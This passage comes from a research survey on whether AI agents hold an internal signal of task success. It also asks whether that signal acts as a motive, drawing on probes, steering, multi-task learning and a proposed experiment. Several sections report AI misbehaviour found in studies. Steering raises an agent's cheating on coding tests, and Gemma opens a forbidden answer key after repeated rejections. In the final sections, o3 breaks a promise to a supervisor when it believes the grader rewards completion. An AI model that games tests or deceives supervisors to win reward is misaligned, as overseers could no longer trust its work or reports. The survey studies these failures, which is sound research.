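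General ability also needs checking at each steering strength. In Qwen, steering along the task badness direction at −0.25 changed scores on four benchmarks by less than two points. At −0.5, scores fell by 5.8 points on school mathematics and by 3.7 on a hard multiple-choice exam. These losses are small, yet the agent could no longer tell when a test had failed, so benchmark scores are not a sufficient check. The agent also solved the ordinary version of the Astropy task in all 20 attempts at −0.5, because on a solvable task it is correct to believe that the tests have passed.

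Training can cause a similar problem. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on documents that present failure in a better light. Of the five interventions they tested, this one reduced rule-breaking most, by 39 points on identical conversation histories. But the rate at which the model repaired corrupted steps in a mathematical argument also fell by 22.7 points. Anyone who reduces a failure signal should therefore test the model on tasks that depend on noticing failure.

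### Strengths that occur naturally

As with the maze axis, steering moves the model much further than ordinary inputs do. Before a cheat, Qwen's task badness score rose by about 2.3% of the hidden state's length, while the main experiments steered by 25%. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their effective doses are about ten times the natural rise.

On the second Astropy bug, a push of 12.5% raised cheating from 41% to 75%, which multiplies the odds of cheating by about 4.3. If the log-odds change in proportion to the push, a push of 2.3% would multiply the odds by about 1.3 and raise cheating from 41% to about 48%. That would be a real effect, but much smaller than the headline result. This rough estimate could be too low, because the researchers steered a single layer and a natural state may involve many.

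Jhaveri and colleagues review experiments on the pain direction that show a larger gap between natural and steered states. Steering along this direction raised the rate of harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%, while a fear vector of the same length had no such effect. But when the context alone raised the score on this direction, the model never chose the harmful option.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tested the effect of natural failure by rejecting Gemma's answers up to seven times and then giving it a chance to break a rule. Gemma misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all the rise came from opening a forbidden answer key. Probes for frustration and desperation, read just before each opportunity, predicted when Gemma would misbehave. But steering toward desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4.0 points, about the same as the 4.2-point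 drop from steering in a random direction. The researchers steered only weakly and call this weak evidence against desperation having a causal role. The rejections may have increased cheating through some other part of the network, or the desperation direction may have needed stronger steering to have an effect.

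## Breadth of training and unity of representation

An agent trained in a thousand environments might benefit from a general measure of success, whereas an agent trained in only one maze can rely on how close it is to the cheese. If broad training unifies the success signal, the studies described so far may disagree partly because their models were trained on different ranges of tasks.

### Reusing one computation

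Suppose a network trains in 100 environments, and in each one the agent receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a stated goal in time. The network could learn a separate way of estimating value for each environment, or one method that compares the current situation with the goal. The shared method needs fewer weights, and experience in every environment improves it.

*Learning Model Bias* (2019) analyses the saving when n tasks share a representation network with W_R weights and each has its own output network with W_O weights. The average number of weights per task is then W_O + W_R/n. If W_R is 1,000,000, W_O is 1,000 and n is 100, this comes to 11,000 weights per task, compared with 1,001,000 if each task had a separate network. If the two sizes are swapped, sharing saves almost nothing, and the network in effect learns the tasks separately.

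Smaller networks seem to share more of their representations across tasks. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) trained a simulated rodent on several tasks and found that networks with fewer layers encoded behaviours such as running more similarly from one task to another. This is evidence about representations of movement, not of task success.

Training on many tasks can also push a network towards a shared representation. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, trained networks to answer yes-or-no questions about inputs that depended on five hidden quantities. When there were at least as many questions as quantities, a linear readout fitted on half of the input range also worked on the other half. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*,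 proved a related result for networks that receive noisy evidence.

Suppose there are two quantities, x₁ and x₂, and the network must give the probability that x₁ + x₂ is positive and the probability that x₁ − x₂ is positive. Because the evidence is noisy, each probability reveals how far the sum or difference is from zero. If the sum is 0.4 and the difference is 0.2, then x₁ is 0.3 and x₂ is 0.1. The correct probabilities therefore determine both quantities, so the hidden state must contain both. If the network had to give only the first probability, its hidden state could contain just the sum.

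But a shared representation of the situation does not guarantee a shared success signal. If success means a positive sum of two hidden quantities in one environment and a positive difference in another, it varies along (1, 1) in the first and (1, −1) in the second. These directions are perpendicular, so a success probe trained in one environment would perform at chance in the other. The theorem supports a single success signal only if success depends on the hidden quantities in the same way in every environment.

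Vafidis and colleagues add that the tasks should constrain the network simultaneously, and that networks cued to do one task at a time typically don't develop such representations. An agent is usually in one environment at a time. But Johnston and Fusi found their result surprisingly robust when the tasks depended on context.

### Recognising the environment

An agent that can tell which environment it is in can use a separate rule to judge success in each, without a general concept of success. For example, it can treat having the right item in the basket as a sign of success in a web shop, and a passing test as a sign of success in a code repository.

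*Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that training on a fixed set of levels encourages agents to identify the level and remember what to do there. In CoinRun, a game where the coin is at the end of the level, an agent can identify the level from its background or from a detail such as two enemies before the first platform.

Value estimates make this worse because, as *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, accurate ones require details that the policy doesn't need. A good CoinRun agent takes between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.999, the value at the start is about 9.5 in the shortest levels and 6.1 in the longest. The agent can't see the end of the level from the start, but a critic that recognises the background can predict this difference in value.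 This fits the finding, described in the discussion of game agents, that separate critics hold more information about the level than shared networks do.

### What a generalist has to remember

A theoretical result in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) bears on both arguments. The paper considers an agent that must pursue many goals in several environments without being told which one it is in. In its example, a corridor ends in a fork that looks the same in two environments, but the "up" button moves the agent up in one and down in the other, so the correct button depends on the environment.

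Their first theorem states that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both versions must have different memory states at the fork. Let ε be the most reward the agent gives up relative to the best policy, ρ the probability that a good policy reaches the fork, t the number of steps to get there, γ the discount factor, and g the value lost by choosing the wrong button. The distance between the two distributions of memory states, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap, is at least

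1 − 2ε / (ρ γᵗ g)

when the agent reaches the fork at the same step in both versions. With ε = 0.05, ρ = 1, γᵗ = 0.9 and g = 0.5, the distance is at least 0.78.

The second theorem shows that a memory good enough to estimate values for many related goals also contains an approximate model of what each action does. For example, if a goal gives a reward of 1 when the next step leads into the upper arm, its value is the probability of going there. An agent that can estimate the values of enough such goals therefore has estimates of the transition probabilities.

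These theorems assume that a goal gives the same reward in every environment. That is the condition under which reusing one value computation makes sense, so the theorems can't show that training produces this reuse. The first theorem also assumes a single policy output for all environments and a shared situation that calls for different actions.

The theorems allow a single success signal, computed from a model of the world and the current goal, but they don't require one. The first theorem forces the memory to distinguish the environments, but the success signal can still be shared. Once the agent knows which version of the fork it is in, its chance of reaching the goal is the same in both, so its memory can differ completely between the versions while its value estimate is identical.

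Yamin and colleagues tested the theory on small agents. An agent without memory succeeded in 19% of episodes, and agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88%. A probe for which version of the world the agent was in performed at chance when the agents first reached the fork. When they returned to the fork after trying an arm, the probe was 97% to 100% accurate for agents with memory and still at chance for the agent without memory. The researchers did not train a probe for success.

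### More levels and more tasks

The closest measurement of whether a critic reuses its computation is evidence against unification. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the "stiffness" of critics in Procgen games. Stiffness is the cosine similarity between the weight changes that would improve the value estimates for two different states. When it is high, learning the value of one state improves the estimate for the other. Stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose to 200, which suggests that the critics were memorising more.

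However, the total amount of training was the same regardless of the number of levels, so each level supplied less data when there were more levels. Two hundred levels may also be too few. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found substantial overfitting in CoinRun with fewer than 4,000 levels, and noticeable overfitting even with 16,000. A critic might learn a general rule only when there are too many levels to memorise.

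Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) varied the breadth of training more directly in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*. In their gridworld, Banyan, an agent must make a goal object by combining and transforming other objects in the right order. The researchers can separately vary the map layouts, the objects and the structure of the recipes. They trained agents on one set of tasks and then switched them to a new set.

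Agents with more varied training started the new set of tasks closer to the success rate they had reached on the old set. Their value estimates also had smaller TD errors when the tasks switched. This is the best evidence that broad training makes value estimates carry over to new tasks. It doesn't show that a single success direction is responsible, because the rules for combining objects are the same in every task. An agent that had learned those rules would make better predictions whether or not its success signal was shared across tasks.

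Too much variety also limited how well agents learned new task sets. Over a sequence of ten task sets, agents trained with moderate variety raised their final success rate on each set from about 0.69 to 0.94. At the highest variety, the rate rose only from about 0.79 on the third set to 0.81 on the tenth. Yet these agents improved from 0.77 to 0.93 on the first set without seeing it again. Seth and colleagues suggest that training kept improving what the tasks had in common at the expense of what was specific to each new set. The gain on old tasks disappeared when each task set had its own policy output, so it seems to depend on sharing that output.

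Language-model agents trained in a single environment transfer less well to others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models in one of five text environments and tested them in the other four. Most improved slightly in the new environments, but training the 7B model in BabyAI, a gridworld with written instructions, cut its WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. *Gym-V* (2026) found similar losses among visual tasks and attributed the worst to a "default strategy" that works in the training environment and fails in the new one. These results measure only behaviour, and a model could judge its chances of success the same way in every environment while still using a strategy that fails in some of them.

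### Early goals and salient features

Agents can also be trained in environments one after another, and then the order matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents then trained on a second object. The full set had 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects, and the analysis of preferences used 108 of them. The researchers then tested each agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

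The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage lasted through the second, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one.

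The researchers explain this with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. An object's value is φ · Sw, where φ lists its features and the matrix S describes how readily the agent learns to value each one. Training on a goal raises its value to a target T by the smallest possible change in w:

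w_new = w + [(T − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Suppose T is 2, all features are equally easy to learn, and w starts at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. A red diamond then has a value of 1, so training on it adds 0.5 each to "red" and "diamond".

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
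| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After the second sequence, a red cross is worth 2.5 and a red diamond only 2, although the agent trained on the diamond last. If the cross shape were twice as salient as the color red, the first stage would have given "cross" 1.6 of the 2 points and "red" 0.4.

When fitted only to agents with one training stage, the model also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order explains little of the variation. The researchers trained each agent only once, which makes individual cases less reliable.

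In this study, broader training made agents pursue more kinds of object by adding to the features they valued, with no sign of a general preference for whatever counts as success. But the agents saw only an image, with no description of the goal, so they had no way to learn that the goal could change from one maze to the next. The ten numbers also come from the agents' choices, and the researchers didn't look for a success signal in the hidden states.

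### The learning method and the demands of the task

Even when the environments are the same, the training algorithm affects what a network represents. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two nearly identical networks to find their way through a branching maze, one with PPO and the other with DQN, which has no actor but learns the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value.

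DQN and PPO both solved the maze. DQN gave similar hidden states to positions that are equivalent by symmetry and so have the same value, while PPO did so for positions that require the same move. A third algorithm, which gathers experience as PPO does but learns values, grouped positions as DQN did. PPO's critic estimated value less accurately, although it shared a network with the actor.

Reinforcement learning in language models usually adjusts the policy directly, and the algorithm used in the emoji maze has no critic. Broad training may therefore put less pressure on a language model to organise its hidden states by value than on a DQN agent. Halvagal and colleagues say it is unknown whether and how such training changes a language model's representations.

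An agent's representations also depend on what its environment demands, not only on how often the agent encounters it. In Liu and Borisyuk (2024), *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, agents learned a maze with a shortcut that was sometimes closed by a pink wall. Agents that saw the wall more often encoded it more strongly at first, but by the end of training, agents that had learned to use the wall in planning their route encoded it most strongly. By analogy, experiencing success and failure in many environments may not create a general success signal unless the agent's choices depend on that signal.

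### One model before and after

A language model might also have a general signal of task success before any reinforcement learning. The emoji maze study suggests this, because its vectors worked in the model before reinforcement learning. The breadth of reinforcement learning would then matter little, since pretraining on text is already far broader.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project by Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), compared one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, before and after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The model had already learned from worked solutions to Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The AUROC of a probe for correct answers, read at the end of the reasoning, rose from 0.904 to 0.980. The average AUROC within single problems rose from 0.882 to 0.927, so better recognition of easy problems doesn't fully explain the gain.

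Most of the signal was therefore there beforehand, and a probe trained on one version had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on the other. Steering along the probe's direction changed accuracy no more than steering along a random direction did. The study covers a single task, which the "before" model had already been trained on, so it can't show whether the signal became more general.

Studies of other probes are useful mainly for how to make such comparisons:

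- *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that probe accuracy for information in the prompt rose from 0.787 to 0.953 when OLMo-2-7B learned from example answers, then levelled off through two later stages. A before-and-after test therefore needs the pretrained model as well as the version just before reinforcement learning.
- *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning alone. Their hidden states were almost identical (cosine of 0.9998 or higher), so a probe would have survived whatever it measured.
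- *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used both a "frozen" probe, fitted on the original model, and one refitted after each stage. In some runs the frozen probe still ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but its scores had shifted so far that the original threshold no longer worked.
- *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes from a base model kept working after further training when they read the tokens of a text, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. The choice of token can therefore change the conclusion.

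### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied the number of training environments and then measured how well a success probe transfers. Two sets of training runs, one with agents that have never seen human text and one with a language model, could fill the gap.

The first set would use a modified Banyan in which each world has its own rules for combining objects. Agents would train on 1, 16, 256 or 4,096 worlds, mixed together from the start so that the order of the worlds has no effect. In half the runs, each world would have its own colours, so an agent could recognise it at once. In the other half, the worlds would look alike, and the agent would have several attempts in a row to work out the rules.

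All runs would have the same number of training steps, except for extra runs on 256 worlds with 16 times as many. These extra runs would give each world as much data as in the 16-world runs, which would separate the effect of breadth from the effect of having less data per world. Five runs per condition would make 50 agents, a sixth of the number Brown and Young trained. The critic should be a separate network and the probes should read the actor, because a critic with a single output for all worlds would force a shared value direction into the last layer, as in the multi-game agents.

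The second set would start from one pretrained model that handles text and images. Each copy of the model would train on 4, 32 or 256 of the 520 environments in *TRON* (2026), which generates visual reasoning problems with exact rewards. The researchers would first check that training had changed the hidden states. The test environments would be text crafting, web shopping, household tasks and code repair, which look nothing like the training environments.

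In both sets, the researchers would run the test outlined earlier for agent probes, using only environments that no agent had trained in and fitting each probe on half of them. Every agent needs the same half, because fitting a probe on more tasks improves its transfer even when the network stays the same. Each network would also read the same recorded attempts, so that differences in skill don't change the mix of successes and failures. One number would summarise the two within-task AUROCs:

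U = (A_moved − 0.5) / (A_refitted − 0.5)

where A_moved is the AUROC of the probe on the new environments and A_refitted is that of a probe fitted there. If these are 0.65 and 0.80, U is 0.5. U means little when A_refitted is itself near 0.5, so both numbers should appear alongside it. Networks with random weights and the pretrained model would provide the baselines, along with a probe on the raw observations.

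| View | Agents trained from scratch | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Broad training unifies the signal | U rises with the number of worlds, even when they are easy to recognise | U rises with the number of environments and ends above the pretrained level |
| Each environment has its own signal | U stays near 0 when worlds are easy to recognise, but may rise when they look alike | U stays near 0, however many environments the model trains in |
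| Pretraining on text supplies the signal | U stays low | U is high before reinforcement learning and hardly changes |
| The shared signal is self-judgement | No prediction, since these agents can't give a verdict | U is high, but the probe ranks failures the model believes are successes above successes it doubts |

The largest Banyan runs matter most for the first two views. If U falls as the number of worlds grows to 256 but has risen again by 4,096 worlds, each view would be right at a different scale, and the falling stiffness in Procgen would correspond to the early part of the curve.

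## From a success signal to a motive

Even if those experiments produced a probe that detects success equally well in a crafting game, a web shop and a code repository, the agent might not be trying to succeed. An agent has success as a motive if it chooses actions because it predicts that they will succeed, and continues to do so when its circumstances change. Inferring this motive from an accurate probe requires five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

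| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Decoding: the hidden states contain information about success | A probe predicts success on new attempts |
| Computation: the network worked this information out, and the probe did not | The probe scores well above a control that only the probe could have learned, and above a probe on the raw input |
| Use: later parts of the network depend on the information | Changing it changes the output more than comparable random changes do |
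| Selection: the agent picks the action with the highest predicted success | Raising the prediction for one option makes the agent choose it more often |
| Persistence: the agent keeps pursuing success when the means or the reward change | The agent finds new means, and changing the reward shows which kind of success it pursues |

### A critic that chooses nothing

Suppose a maze agent was trained with PPO, using separate networks for the actor and the critic. The critic's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden state, so a linear probe on that state can recover the value estimate exactly. At a fork, the critic might value the left square at 8.2 and the right square at 7.4, while the actor goes left with a probability of 0.9. After training, swapping the two estimates doesn't change that probability, and developers can delete the critic without changing how the agent plays.

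During training, the critic's estimates helped form the agent's habit of going left, but the agent doesn't use them when it moves. The CoinRun agent that ran straight through the spot where its critic's value estimate was highest is a real example.

A DQN agent is designed to select actions by their estimated value, so swapping its estimates would make it go right. When an actor and critic share a network, only an experiment can show whether the actor uses the value information in the hidden state. The same is true of language models, whose hidden states hold many quantities that may or may not affect the next word.

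### What the probe adds

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that read the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of the 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have represented these arbitrary pairings, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

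| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate, but the large one could have learned almost anything. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, one can't tell whether the probe found relevant structure or exploited something spurious.

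*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other weaknesses of probing. Probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, so a probe's score needs a baseline. Belinkov also notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. They are even harder to build for success, which is a property of a whole attempt.

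Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the method for their probes of step-by-step solutions. Besides the shuffled labels from their transfer test, they used a control that gave each position in the solution its own random label. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 on their own tasks, compared with 0.615 for the random labels and 0.552 for the shuffled ones. The selectivity is 0.22 against the random labels and 0.28 against the shuffled ones, so a token's position explains only a small part of what the probes read. These controls address only position, so they wouldn't catch the difficulty confound in agent probes. Detecting that requires a within-task AUROC.

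### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

Passing a control task does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment in which models learned a task from data where one property never varied. Probes could still read that property from the hidden states, even though it was useless for the task.

Interventions have given mixed evidence on whether models use the information that probes find. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, researchers deleted grammatical information by repeatedly training probes and removing the directions they found. Some properties that probes read well mattered little for predicting words. In another, researchers adjusted hidden states using a probe for whether a verb should be singular or plural, and the model got better at sentences that test this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore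 recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses and confirming them with interventions.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested whether their signal could change the model's answers. Before the model gave a direct answer, they rotated its last hidden state toward a direction built from that question's own successful and failed states. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%. When they instead used one direction per task, averaged over its questions, accuracy stayed at 46%, even on the questions included in the average.

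So a probe's signal can carry over between tasks even when the averaged direction doesn't improve the answers. This is probably because a question's own direction contains its answer, or the steps toward it, and averaging removes that information. The researchers needed the answer key to build these directions. A general signal that a solution is on track couldn't supply the solution, so the null result is stronger evidence against a shared problem-solving direction than against a shared estimate of success.

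### GPT-OSS in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent's behaviour and hidden states together. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a grid showing its own position, the walls and a goal, and chose one move at a time. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from completely open to maze-like.

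On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent seems to respond to the task rather than the layout.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with a key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time in that grid, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

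An agent that chose moves only to maximize its chance of reaching the goal would have no reason to detour for the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also explain the detours, since it describes keys and doors at length and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before opening a door. The 75% figure is also based on few moves, since only about 3% were non-optimal, and roughly half of random moves would approach the key.

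Next, the researchers looked for a map in the hidden states. They trained probes to predict a cell's contents from its coordinates and the hidden state at the end of the prompt. A probe with one hidden layer was right up to 75.7% of the time, and a linear probe 39.1% of the time on the same grids. Several cells near the goal were labelled as the goal, but the most likely goal cell was on average less than two steps from the real one.

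Arghal and colleagues take the linear probe's failure as a sign that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but the probe's design may explain the failure instead. A linear probe adds a score for the hidden state to a score for the coordinates, so the hidden state can't change which coordinates look like the goal. The probe would fail even if the model stored the goal's position along a simple direction. The larger probe can score coordinates differently depending on the hidden state, but Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that a probe of that size needs a control.

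The quantity closest to success in this study is the distance to the goal, since a state's value in these grids depends on it. Probes estimated this distance with an average error of about three steps and explained 36% to 47% of its variance. Larger grids have longer routes, so part of the probes' accuracy could come from detecting grid size.

The researchers also checked the agent's mistakes against its own decoded map, and 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on that map. They conclude that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But more of the agent's moves were optimal in the real grid (about 87%) than on the decoded map (82.5%). Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were optimal in the real grid, depending on grid size. The decoded map is therefore at best a partial copy of whatever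 the model acts on.

Another probe predicted the next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards (chance was 25%). For plans of five moves or more, it was more accurate before the reasoning than after. Reasoning seems to make the model represent its next move more clearly but its longer plan less clearly.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states by copying them from one run into another. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the correct move, and kept the pairs where the model moved correctly in both. They copied hidden states at four places in the text, including those the probes had read. Copying at any one of three layers never changed the move in 456 runs. Copying at all layers at once changed it only at the tokens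 of the grid or the token just before the move, which is close to replacing the map or the answer itself. In control pairs with the same correct move, copying left the move unchanged in all 144 runs.

The researchers conclude that the information is spread across layers and leave the causal link as an open problem. Their study gives evidence that the information can be decoded and that the agent computes some of it. It does not prove that the agent uses any of the quantities they probed, and the agent's pursuit of the goal shows only in its behaviour.

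### Whether agents pursue reward

Even if a success signal does select actions, the agent could be pursuing the task's completion, the grader's approval or something that merely went along with both in training. Take a coding agent whose usual reward comes from passing tests:

| What the agent has learned | The usual test command stops working | The agent learns that the grader now rewards only tidy formatting |
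|---|---|---|
| A habit | Keeps typing the command | Edits code as before |
| To make the code work | Finds another way to run the tests | Still fixes the bug |
| To satisfy the grader | Finds another way to run the tests | Tidies the file and leaves the bug |

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, credit Turner with the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward. Turner argues that trained agents do not, in general, aim at reward, because reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action. If a maze agent reached the cheese because it was heading for the top-right corner, its tendency to head for that corner becomes stronger. A desire for reward becomes stronger only if it was already helping to choose actions.

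Selecting agents for high reward doesn't get around this, because it selects equally for everything that correlates with reward. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants and produced animals that want food and mates. Similarly, training rewarded the CoinRun agent for getting the coin, and it learned to run to the end of the level.

The argument is weaker for language models, which have read about graders, tests and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about what the grader will reward can therefore be present from the start for training to strengthen, and training across many environments could favour them. Suppose a run covers 100 environments equally. A habit that helps in one web shop is reinforced in only a hundredth of the training, while asking what will count as success can help in every environment. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a post about how reward-seeking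 might emerge, makes this argument on the condition that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others. If a general success signal already exists before reinforcement learning, as the maze axis suggests, training might lead the model to select actions by their predicted success.

But asking "what would complete this task?" is as general as asking "what will the grader accept?", and both earn the same reward wherever the grader is accurate. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that people justify quite different predictions about AI motives in the same way, by arguing that each motive would produce behaviour that scores well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other candidate motives that generalise just as easily, such as wanting each action reinforced or wanting to be deployed. And *Physics of RL* itself says that reward-seeking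 need not develop even in an infinitely long training run.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this by measuring behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it, for two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

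| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. The researchers also tested style preferences, such as whether the grader or the users prefer double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though not on every test. Their choices changed little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after other training had taught it to cheat on tests.

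This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend on what earns reward. It qualifies Turner's conclusion for language models, but does not support the older idea that reward automatically becomes the goal. The experiment does not show why the model satisfies graders, since a model that does so for its own sake would act the same as one that does so to avoid modification. It also did not test for a success signal in the hidden states.

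### How far each finding goes

| Finding | Claim it supports so far | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for right answers and agent failures | Decoding | Much of the agents' score comes from task difficulty |
| The self-judgement direction (Lu) | Computation | The study reads hidden states without changing them |
| The CoinRun critic | Computation | The actor ignores it in new situations |
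| Maps and plans in GPT-OSS (Arghal and colleagues) | Decoding, some computation | Patching single layers never changed a move |
| Gemma's verdict on its own answers (Kumaran and colleagues) | Use | A verdict is a report, not a choice of action |
| The maze axis (Han and colleagues) | Use | Steering shows effects far larger than natural inputs do |
| The value axis (Jiang and colleagues) | Use | Steering an option's value did not make the model choose it |
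| Task badness in Gemma (Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues) | Use, with an effect on cheating | It worked on one of two tasks, and nobody has shown that the model compares options |
| The cheese channels (Mini and colleagues) | Selection | They mark a place, and the agent may leave the cheese for the corner |
| Beliefs about the grader in o3 (Højmark and colleagues) | Persistence, in behaviour only | Nobody has found the internal signal behind it |

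An experiment could connect the results at the two ends of this table. Researchers would build a success direction in the late o3 checkpoint before fine-tuning the copies, then measure it as each copy considers breaking the promise. If the direction tracks the grader's approval, breaking the promise should score high in the copy that believes the grader rewards completion and low in the other. Removing the direction should then shrink the gap between 87% and 9% more than removing comparable random directions does.

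A test of selection also needs situations in which only the goal differs. *EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on such situations, changing the goal while holding the state and history fixed. On a checkout page, an agent told to buy now should place the order, and one told to revise its selection should go back to the cart. An agent that relies on habit will do the same thing in both cases. If a success signal selects the action, its scores for the two buttons should swap when the goal changes, and artificially swapping the scores should make the agent press the wrong button.
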